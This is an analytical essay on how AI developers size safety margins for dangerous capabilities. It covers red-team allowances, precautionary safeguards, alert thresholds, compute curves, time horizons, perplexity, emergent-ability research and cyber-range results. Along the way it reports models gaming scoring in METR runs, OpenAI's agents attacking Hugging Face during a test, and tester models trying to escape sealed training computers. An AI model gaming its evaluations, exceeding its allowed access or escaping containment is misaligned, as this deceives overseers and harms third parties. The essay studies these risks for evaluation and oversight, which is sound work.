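A developer that doesn't state its safety margin as a multiple of compute still has to allow for whatever its tests missed. It can make its testers work as hard as a real attacker would, add safeguards whenever it can't rule out danger, or set an alert threshold below the test score it considers dangerous. Researchers have also proposed reporting a curve instead of a single score, and measuring the margin by the length of task a model can finish or by how well it predicts text.

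### Matching the adversary

A red-team allowance is a judgment, in words, of how much further real adversaries could push a model than expert testers did. To make one, a developer decides whom it is worried about, perhaps a science graduate working alone or a team with millions of dollars. It then uses testers with at least the skill, time and tools such an adversary would have. If the testers get nothing dangerous out of the model, the developer judges whether the adversary could have done better and explains its reasoning. Anthropic adopted this approach in 2024, along with informal forecasts, when it decided it could not confidently predict how large its buffer, then 6x, should be.

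Testers usually have weeks to try to break a model's safeguards, while attackers may keep trying for years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind would compensate for this. The testers might be told exactly how the safeguards work, or attack a version with looser ones. If they still fail, an attacker without those advantages would probably need much more effort to succeed. Shah and colleagues also want the testers to be separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that both groups are less likely to miss the same things.

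The main weakness is that, as Google DeepMind concedes, there is no clear boundary to how much elicitation is enough. Competent teams can get very different results from the same model. In 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one of its Claude Sonnet models on a set of AI research tasks. METR had earlier got 0.51 from that model on the same tasks. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. Still, a team that had seen only the lower score might well have written that the model had "modest" room for improvement.

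Outsiders also have little to check when an allowance is stated only in words. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and found that many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Anthropic writes in its July 2026 policy that it cannot yet say in much detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would like independent bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and another senior officer make the final decision, though the company must bring in an outside reviewer in some cases.

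A developer can make its judgment more definite by comparing its testers with a known group of people. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one attempt, based on the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding such flaws as the hundreds of bounty participants combined. It built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal met in October.

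"At least as good as several hundred paid outsiders" is much more informative than "expert testing". But Anthropic graded the comparison itself, and the exercise tested its filters rather than what the model could do without them. The comparison also provides little evidence about the most capable attackers. Anthropic had set the goal partly because it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than its existing methods could simulate, and a system that matches bounty hunters may still be less capable than a state's specialists.

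OpenAI also uses its strongest models as testers. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of them trying to break out of the sealed-off computers on which the company trains new models. These testers improve as the models do, which helps with the problem of effort. However, they may share the blind spots of the models they stand in for, which is the problem Shah and colleagues wanted to avoid by separating testers from builders.

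### Precaution when danger cannot be ruled out

A developer can also avoid estimating the distance to the threshold by treating a model as dangerous unless staff can show otherwise, a rule Anthropic adopted in 2024. Anthropic first added stronger safeguards under this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 safeguards (ASL-3). These include filters on what the model will discuss and tighter security for its weights. Anthropic could no longer rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time without these safeguards because it judged that model to be below the threshold.

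OpenAI has followed similar reasoning under its Preparedness Framework, which has two danger thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs stronger safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as High for biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it took the same precaution for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. By 1 September, OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level.

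The weakness of this approach is that it gives little warning. Doubt arises when a model is already near the threshold, so the developer needs the next set of safeguards ready by then. OpenAI went from its first High designation in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in seven months. When it announced its doubts about Astra, it also paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls, which suggests that some of that work was not ready for the new standard. Later in August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework itself and that its new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead.

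Defenders can reply that a developer willing to stop needs less warning, but stopping prevents only the harm a model would have done later. By November 2026, OpenAI had paused some internal training, held back a successor called GPT-6.1 Astra, and begun requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. These were real sacrifices, and OpenAI made them without any numerical margin. In July, however, before any of these pauses, its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. If a model can do harm while a developer is still training or testing it, the developer needs to know that dangerous capabilities are close before it starts to doubt that the model is safe.

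The developer also decides what the stronger safeguards are. A new version of Anthropic's policy, in force from 14 May 2025, narrowed the level 3 security standard so that the company no longer had to protect its model weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that the danger at this level comes from many people using an unfiltered model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. This reason is plausible, but Anthropic lowered the requirement eight days before it released Opus 4 and first had to meet the standard.

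### Alarms on the test's own scale

A developer can set an alert at a particular test score. Shah and colleagues describe matching each danger threshold to a score on a set of tasks, then preparing safeguards according to forecasts of when models will reach that score. Google's current framework adds an alert level slightly below each threshold. For example, if a score of 80% on a set of hacking tasks marks the danger threshold, an alert might go off at 60%.

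This removes the calibration step that caused trouble for the 6x buffer, because the developer chooses the alarm score directly.

However, the gap has to be wide enough, and on this scale the allowances add up:

danger score − alert score ≥ largest rise between tests + points that weak elicitation missed

If a model might gain 25 points between tests, and better elicitation might add another 10, the alert for an 80% threshold should be set at 45%. An alert at 60% could come too late, since a model that scored 55% on one test might reach 80% by the next.

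The second allowance can be very large. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 out of 1 on its only test of AI research ability. When it later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts, the result rose to about 0.72.

A developer can deal with much of this by fixing the scoring method in advance and giving the model as many attempts as an attacker would make. It can then set the gap based on how far scores rose between earlier tests, but it still has to assume that future rises will resemble past ones. Shah and colleagues' approach explicitly relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general abilities won't jump sharply when compute and research effort grow gradually. Alert levels therefore share an important assumption with compute-equivalent margins.

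### Curves in place of scores

If a developer reports that a model solved 35% of a set of tasks, that figure depends on how much inference compute the model had. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, proposes reporting how the success rate changes with compute. AISI's researchers run a model with a range of budgets, counted in tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and plot its success rate against the budget.

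Suppose two models each solve 35% of a set of tasks with 10 million tokens. With 100 million tokens, one solves 50% and the other 36%. A report that gives only the score at 10 million would make them look equally capable, although the first is much more useful to an attacker who can afford more tokens. If a model's score is still rising when the test ends, the developer knows that the score is only a lower bound. If it has levelled off, using more tokens in the same way probably won't help an attacker much. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would show how large a budget a test needs before a model stops reaching harder tasks.

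Noam Brown also argued for curves in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. He said that single-number benchmarks hide trends that matter for safety, and that companies should update their preparedness frameworks to account for realistic use with large amounts of compute.

A curve of scores against token budgets uses compute that the tester measured, so nobody has to convert tokens into an equivalent amount of training. A developer can decide what an attacker could afford and read off the score at that budget. If the price of tokens then falls by a factor of ten, the developer can read the score at ten times as many tokens on the same curve. AISI points out that falling prices put large token budgets within reach of more people, so an ability that is too expensive to be a concern this year may become one without any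 change to the model.

The objection is that a curve shows only what happens if someone spends more on this model with these tools, and a margin has to cover more than that. Better tools could raise the whole curve, and a plateau may mean only that the testers' software gave the model no good way to use more tokens. A curve for today's model also doesn't show how the next one will perform, and AISI found that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones did. Curves are also expensive to produce, and AISI lists as an open question whether testers can predict performance at high budgets from cheaper runs.

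AISI and Brown could answer that no single measurement covers everything, but that a curve removes one source of uncertainty from the developer's judgment. That seems right, because a developer that publishes a curve no longer has to guess how much its spending limit affected the result, at least up to the largest budget it tried. It still needs an allowance for new techniques and for growth between tests.

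### Margins in task length

METR measures models by their time horizon, which is the length of the tasks they complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. A developer could state its safety margin in the same unit. If a model would become dangerous once it could complete tasks that take an expert 100 hours, and its horizon was 25 hours, the margin would be fourfold. Most people can picture a week-long job more easily than a sixfold increase in effective compute.

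In June 2026, METR published time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. A model cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing it as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Counting such runs as failures gives a shorter horizon than counting them as successes.

If the danger threshold were 100 hours, the three figures would lead to opposite conclusions. At 11.3 hours, the margin is almost ninefold. At 71 hours, it is a factor of 1.4, about what remained of Anthropic's buffer in the worst case. At more than 270 hours, the model is already well past the threshold. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, so a developer that chose one and reported its margin to the nearest whole number would still be giving false precision, in hours instead of compute.

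METR did not consider the figures robust. It had warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and two of the three figures are well above that.

The horizon also depends on the token budget. For the most capable models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the estimated horizon rises from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget grows from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. AISI defines the horizon as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is a stricter measure than METR's. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed budget tends to cut off the longest ones first, and those matter most for the estimate.

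Supporters of task length can say that people can at least investigate these disagreements. Someone can read the runs in which Sol cheated and ask whether the same shortcut would have worked for a real attacker. A run should count as a success if the model broke into a system by an unexpected route, but not if it only fooled the scoring program. Nobody can inspect a sixfold difference in effective compute in this way. A developer that used task length would need to publish its scoring rule and token budget along with the hours, and would need longer tasks than METR has now.

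### A limit on how well a model predicts text

In the newest proposal, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

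Under his proposal, developers would agree not to go past a certain level until they could understand and monitor their models better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. It doesn't name a level, and it says that interpreting the standards will take "some degree of judgment".

Perplexity is closely related to effective compute. It is the exponential of test loss, the measure that Anthropic suggested in 2023 for calculating effective compute:

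perplexity = e^(test loss)

Developers that agree on a limit in perplexity would use a familiar scale and would not have to estimate how much compute older methods would have needed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR staff member who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing AI development but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient training.

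According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself listed several problems with perplexity. Developers measure it on different texts, so their figures are hard to compare. It doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also misses improvements made after the main training run. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. This last problem is serious for a safety margin, which has to cover such improvements.

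No model can predict text perfectly, so the lowest possible loss is above zero, but its value is also unknown. If a model improves its test loss from 2.0 to 1.9, it has covered a fifth of the remaining distance if the floor is 1.5, or half if the floor is 1.8. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, which would make a fixed margin on this scale less safe over time.

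He answers the complaint about tasks by arguing that new and surprising abilities mainly emerge when models get better at prediction, so a shared measure of prediction would show when to look for them. Developers could use this measure to decide when to test, much as they used effective compute in the early policies, but it can't show how far a model is from a particular danger.

### What the European code asks for

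The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, of July 2025, requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to be appropriate to the risk and allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, for weak elicitation and other flaws in the assessment, and for safeguards that fail or that someone gets around.

The Code therefore covers more than Anthropic's buffer, which made no allowance for failed safeguards. But the Code sets no unit or minimum size for the margin. A company could apparently state its margin in test scores, hours of human work, a multiple of compute or a probability of harm. Companies have to define measurable levels of risk, which should make purely verbal margins harder to defend, but two companies could still comply with margins that nobody can compare.

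### The numbers left unstated

Most of these alternatives still include a number, though in some it is harder to see. A red-team allowance assumes a ratio between the attacker's effort and the testers'. When a company writes that real attackers would do only "somewhat better" than its testers, it implies that attackers could not reach some multiple of the testers' results, even if nobody has chosen that multiple. An alert level includes a gap in points, which the developer must know to run the test but may not publish. A curve includes the attacker's budget, and a task-length margin includes a token budget and a rule about cheating. These are easier to state than a multiple of training compute because the tester chose them.

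Precaution contains a probability. Let p be the chance that a model has crossed the threshold, H the harm the safeguards would prevent if it has, and K the cost of the safeguards. Leaving other considerations aside, a developer should add the safeguards when

p > K ÷ H

If the harm would be 50 times the cost of the safeguards, a 2% chance of it is enough to justify them, but if it would be only 5 times the cost, the developer can wait until the chance reaches 20%. No test can show that the chance is zero, so a company that says it has "ruled out" danger has decided that some probability is small enough to ignore. Anthropic made such a decision when it released Sonnet 4 without the safeguards it gave Opus 4.

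A reporting schedule can also imply a multiple of compute without stating it. Anthropic's July 2026 policy schedules risk reports every three to six months instead of by growth in effective compute. At the ninefold yearly growth that Anthropic uses as an illustration, effective compute would grow by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 3 in six. The company also promises a separate analysis when it releases a "significantly more capable" model, but doesn't say how large an improvement is significant. Between reports, it relies on a margin large enough to cover any growth it doesn't count as significant.

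The same policy defines its thresholds more exactly. One test for automated AI research is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a cost within a factor of 5 of what the staff cost. The company therefore still uses multiples to define danger, but describes its distance from that danger in words.

A developer can avoid the hidden number only by making its safeguards independent of the test result. Anthropic now plans to maintain or improve its level 3 protections against known types of chemical and biological weapons over time. If it applies them to every model that might be dangerous, it doesn't need to know how far each one is from the threshold for those weapons. It still needs to know how far its models are from the next threshold, which covers help with new kinds of weapons. For that threshold, it recommends protection against attackers with much greater resources.

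## Whether dangerous capabilities rise smoothly with compute

Anyone who uses a compute-equivalent margin assumes that a dangerous ability improves with compute at a roughly predictable rate, as test loss does. A model's chance of completing a long attack may not improve that way, even if the model gets gradually better at every part of it.

### When every step has to succeed

Take an attack with 32 steps, all of which have to succeed. Assume for now that the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the odds at the next. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, then

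chance of completing the attack = p³²

If a model's success rate at each step rises from 90% to 98%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 3% to 52%.

Suppose the log-odds of success at each step, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), rise by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in training compute. Log-odds are convenient because they can keep rising while the probability stays below 100%. If each step starts with a 90% chance of success, the effect of extra compute depends on the size of that fixed amount.

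| Rise in log-odds per tenfold compute | Success per step after 6x | Attacks completed after 6x | Compute needed to complete half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.1% | 20% | 42x |
| 2 | 97.7% | 48% | 6.5x |
| 4 | 99.5% | 85% | 2.5x |

The slopes in this illustration don't come from any real model. If a developer sets its danger threshold at completing half of all attacks, the same test result of 90% per step leaves a compute margin of 42, 6.5 or 2.5 times, depending on a slope that the test didn't measure. A sixfold buffer would be very cautious in the first case and about right in the second, but in the third a model could pass the threshold well before using up the buffer.

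Retries change these figures a great deal. If the attacker can retry each failed step once with the same odds, success per step rises from 90% to 99%, and the model completes 72% of attacks with no extra training. Restarting the whole attack helps less. At 3% per attempt, an attacker needs about 20 attempts for an even chance of success, and the failed ones may alert the defenders.

Real steps also depend on one another. If a model either understands a network or doesn't, the steps tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of completing the attack could be as high as the 90% for a single step. One step may also be much harder than the rest. If 31 steps always succeed and the other succeeds 3.4% of the time, the overall rate is the same as for 32 steps at 90%. But on the middle slope, six times the compute raises that rate to only 14%, compared with 48% when all the steps are equally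 hard. A developer therefore needs to know which steps a model fails at, as well as how often it fails.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether real abilities jump like this. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. The paper gathered dozens of cases from published results. In one, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, while Google's LaMDA models did so until about 10²³. The two thresholds differ by a factor of about five, which is nearly the whole of a sixfold buffer.

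Another case from Wei and colleagues shows how easily people can misread a model's failure. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meaning, even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that the model's design was to blame. Google's PaLM later passed the test with about eight times as much compute and without the design change they had suggested. Wei and colleagues also cautioned that the point at which an ability appears isn't fixed, since better training data can make it appear earlier.

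In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Their explanation applies the arithmetic of the 32-step attack to tokens. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with a probability of about p to the power L. A smooth improvement in p then looks like a sudden one in the share of perfect answers. They acknowledged that tokens aren't independent, but found that the resulting curves resembled the published ones.

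"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. On multiplication and addition problems, larger GPT-3 models seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when only perfect answers counted, but performance improved smoothly with size when the same answers were scored by how many tokens were wrong. On a much larger set of problems, even the smallest models beat chance on the strict score, so earlier tests had been too short to detect a low success rate. The paper also found that over 92% of the claimed jumps in a large public collection of benchmarks appeared under two scoring rules, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only for ranking the correct option first.

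Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six tasks where small models' accuracy was near chance, they found that test loss was already improving. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because some occurred on tasks that didn't require long answers.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, provided better evidence for real thresholds. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same text and tested them on 12 tasks. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and math word problems in English and Chinese, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. To check whether the scoring method caused this threshold, they rescored the exam questions by the probability the model gave to the correct option,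 a continuous score, and found the same turning point. A second continuous score began to improve before that point, but they argued that this score can improve without better answers.

Other work has found similar exceptions. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several tasks on which scores jumped even when answers could earn partial credit, including modular arithmetic and turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once and interprets these as a sign that the models really reorganised.

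Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about most of the abilities first reported as emergent, but they don't seem to have shown that no ability jumps. The work of Du and colleagues has mixed implications for safety margins. Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size, which supports using loss to compare models trained on the same data. But a developer whose best model had a loss of 2.3 would have seen only chance-level exam scores, and could not have told from them that improvement would begin at 2.2.

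### When only the score jumps

Even a jump that comes entirely from strict scoring can be dangerous, because some harms are also all-or-nothing. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that the measure that matters for policy may itself be discontinuous. Giving partial credit makes the graph smoother, but an attacker who can't finish breaking into a network himself gets control of it only if the model completes the attack.

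Partial credit can still give the developer a warning, which is the best use of Schaeffer and colleagues' result. A developer can measure success at each step, watch it rise from 85% to 90%, and calculate how much further it has to rise before whole attacks succeed. A strict score would have stayed close to zero throughout. If step-by-step success improves steadily with compute, the developer can state the remaining distance as a multiple of compute.

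The measurement has to be very accurate, however. Suppose the developer tests 100 steps and the model succeeds at 90. The standard error is about three percentage points. At 87% per step, the model would complete 1% of 32-step attacks, and at 93% it would complete 10%. More trials reduce this error, but they don't correct wrong assumptions about how the steps depend on one another or whether the attacker can retry.

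For some attackers, the harm a model enables rises fairly steadily with the number of steps it completes. A skilled criminal can take over where the model gets stuck, so a model that completes 16 steps saves him time and one that completes 25 saves him more. Completing every step is a threshold capability mainly when the attacker is an amateur or the model acts alone, and a compute margin is hardest to justify in those cases.

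### How far ahead a jump can be predicted

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when models would start to beat chance at a task, using only models that hadn't yet done so. Their method relies on the fact that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would.

1. Take models that score at chance on the task when given only a few examples.
2. Fine-tune them on different numbers of examples. With more examples, weaker models begin to succeed.
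3. Fit a curve to how the starting point moves as the number of examples changes.
4. Extend the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model without fine-tuning should begin to succeed.

The curve was fitted to models with 3 billion parameters and checked against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four tasks were established benchmarks that the larger models had already begun to solve.

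| Task | Furthest successful prediction, in training compute |
|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 4.3x |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 3.9x |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3x |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9x |

Every figure is below the 6x buffer that Anthropic once kept, and only the first exceeds the fourfold growth it allowed between tests. On these tasks, the method could not have predicted an ability six times ahead in compute. It did give some warning, and Snell and colleagues expect that better-chosen training examples would extend it. But they note that OpenAI had predicted performance 1,000 times ahead on tasks where models were already improving. The first sign of progress therefore makes forecasting much easier, but a safety margin has to work before that sign appears.

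On a harder programming benchmark, where all three of Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored close to zero, the method predicted that success would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion, so the predicted threshold was 3.6 to 7.1 times that size. This range is usable and narrower than many defenders of numerical margins would ask for. But nobody could check the prediction, because no larger model trained in the same way was available.

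For a dangerous ability, a developer would need training examples of the dangerous task and would have to make models better at it. A second benefit of doing this is that it shows what a thief could achieve by fine-tuning stolen weights.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend. The tasks were ordinary benchmarks, so 39% isn't an estimate for dangerous capabilities, but the result does mean that a developer can't assume a smooth trend without checking.

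Checking a task's trend once may not be enough either. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of them showed different trends in the two studies. Scores on a set of common-sense questions rose cleanly in one study but went up and down in the other, which offered fewer answer choices. Lourie and colleagues also found that measuring loss on a different body of text could reverse which of two sets of training data seemed to give the better model. A developer that calculates effective compute from loss has to choose which text to measure it on, and its safety margin may depend on that choice.

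They acknowledged that better methods might remove some of these irregularities, and later work partly supports them. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters to find out why small models had been poor guides to large ones. The main cause was careless tuning of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. They found no usable trend in loss when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but found an accurate one with 256.

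So some apparent irregularity comes only from poor experimental practice. But this success was in predicting loss, and the researchers warn that small errors compound when the trend is extended to larger models. They also accept that careful scoring reduces the irregularity in task performance trends but doesn't eliminate it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise describes reliable prediction of task performance as unsolved. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows a simple trend in controlled experiments, but in practice models trained with similar compute can differ widely because developers modify them differently after the main training run.

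### Different results from the same compute

Two training runs can also differ by chance. Every run starts from random initial values and goes through its training data in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Developers usually train only one large model of each kind, so they rarely see what another seed would have produced.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add long numbers, using hundreds of random seeds. They trained the models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40. At many model sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some models succeeding at the longer sums and others failing badly. As model size increased, performance could improve steadily with one seed and jump suddenly with another.

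As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually until success became the most common result. Someone who trained only one model of each size would probably see a jump at that point instead. Success did become possible suddenly, but at a size well below the one at which most runs succeeded. The runs still fell into two groups, successful and unsuccessful, when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous score, so strict marking had not created the split.

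The same pattern appeared in small commercial models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family after part of each model was reset to random values and trained further. Among 80 reset copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, some scored near zero on exam questions and others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. The scores depended mostly on whether a copy had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. All 80 reset copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned this format.

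A safety margin assumes a threshold, but an ability may have no single level of compute at which it arrives, since two runs that differ only in their random seed can use the same compute and get different results. A developer that sets the threshold where a typical run succeeds will underestimate the chance that a lucky run succeeds with less compute, and it could estimate that chance only by training many models. Zhao and colleagues couldn't do that at full scale. Their larger Qwen models varied less, so seeds may matter less for the largest models, which is a reason for some confidence about abilities well within a model's reach. However, their results suggest that runs would vary most on abilities that have only just become possible.

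### A steady index and a 32-step attack

Overall progress in AI looks much smoother than these experiments suggest. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best models' scores on it have risen steadily since 2024. Defenders of compute-equivalent margins can reasonably argue that if general ability grows this steadily, a multiple of compute should indicate roughly how much more capable the next model will be overall.

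However, an average can rise steadily even if each of its components jumps. Imagine an index of 100 tasks, each of which goes from complete failure to complete success at its own level of compute, with those levels spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a thousandfold range. The index rises by one point every time compute grows by 7%, so a sixfold increase predictably adds about 26 points. But the index doesn't show which tasks the models will learn, and the developer needs to know whether the dangerous one is among them.

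Progress on single tasks is uneven in practice. AISI found that newer models do worse than earlier ones on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Its best-known test of a long attack, "The Last Ones", illustrates this unevenness near the point of success. A model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, beginning with reconnaissance, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that AISI scores the attempt by how many of the 32 milestones the model reaches, but tells the model only whether it has finished.

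Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 16 steps, The Decoder reported. In April, AISI announced that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The average thus rose by only six steps, while the completion rate went from zero to 30%. Token budgets also mattered, since no model completed the attack on fewer than 30 million tokens.

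The average also hides that most of the gain came from the attempts Mythos Preview completed. Those three attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. One possible explanation is that a model that gets through a hard stretch somewhere past the middle usually finishes, though averages alone can't establish this.

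Opus 4.6's results also fit poorly with the assumption that the 32 steps are independent and equally hard. If a failed step ended the attempt, an average of 16 completed steps would mean about 95% success per step, and the model would have finished about a fifth of its attempts, but it finished none. The range therefore probably contains some steps that are much harder than others, and a developer using the p³² formula would have predicted completed attacks too early.

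In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3. With ten attempts each, the difference could be due to chance. But the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it finished in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that notable jumps don't always need a new model release. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, which suggests that the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty.

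Neither result shows that the models could do comparable damage to a real, defended company. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and that its release didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair point about harm, which also depends on defenders, safeguards and what attackers want. But the cyber range tested whether models could complete a long attack, and within a few months they went from never doing so to doing so fairly often.

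AISI also estimates how fast models' time horizons on cyber tasks are growing. It first put the doubling time at 8 months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. In May it reported that the newest models had exceeded that trend too. Those figures come from tests that allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens, it found a trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year. If the 4.7-month trend were steeper by the same amount, the doubling time would be about 3 months, though the two estimates cover different periods.

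These are all trends over time. Developers change their training data, methods, compute and the work they do after the main training run between releases, so a rise in capability over six months doesn't isolate the effect of using six times the compute. Any conversion from time to compute also depends heavily on the estimated doubling time. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a sixfold margin lasts a little over 15 months. Over that period, the length of tasks models can complete would grow almost 4 times with a doubling time of 8 months, and almost 10 times with a doubling time of 4.7 months. AISI's revision therefore more than doubled the estimated growth in ability within the same margin.

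Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes a warning that the trend doesn't show when AI will reach specific capability thresholds. Developers are better placed than outsiders to find out, because they save many checkpoints during a training run and know how much compute went into each. They could run a test such as The Last Ones on every checkpoint and see whether completed attacks become more common gradually or all at once. The results would apply to one model family and one kind of attack, but they would measure how ability changes with compute, which none of the public cyber results does.

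## Whether compute can price the effect of particular techniques

To find out whether a sixfold margin is wide enough, a developer has to estimate how much training compute would have the same effect as new tools, better prompts and larger inference budgets.

### How researchers estimate a gain

To calculate a compute-equivalent gain, a researcher needs a larger model that performs as well without the enhancement as the smaller model does with it. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they had to rely on comparisons that other researchers had published.

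Estimates of a technique's gain often came from finding a small model that, with the technique, beat a larger model without it. For example, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model, called a verifier, picked the one most likely to be correct. Together they beat a 175-billion-parameter version that answered without a verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier's gain was more than 26. This method gives only a lower bound, because it doesn't show how much compute the plain model would need to match the enhanced one.

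When they had scores at several sizes, they could fit a line instead. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds b points to a score, and the enhancement adds Δ points, then

gain = 10^(Δ ÷ b)

For example, a better way of training verifiers raised a maths score by 8 points. On the same test, using 200 times the training compute had added 20 points, or about 8.7 points per tenfold increase. The better method was therefore equivalent to using about 8 times the training compute.

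This formula is very sensitive to b. An enhancement that adds 10 points has a gain of 10 if tenfold compute also adds 10 points. The gain is 100 if tenfold compute adds only 5 points, and 100,000 if it adds only 2. The enhancement adds the same 10 points in all three cases, so the gain varies only because the effect of compute does.

### The published gains and a margin of 1.5

Most of the gains Davidson and colleagues found were above 5, and many were above 20. But the same technique could have a large effect on one test and almost none on another.

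| Technique | Large gain | Small gain |
|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | None to speak of on translation |
| Looking up similar text while predicting | 43 on one collection of text | Almost none on two others |
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on a set of language tasks | About 2 on two other tests |
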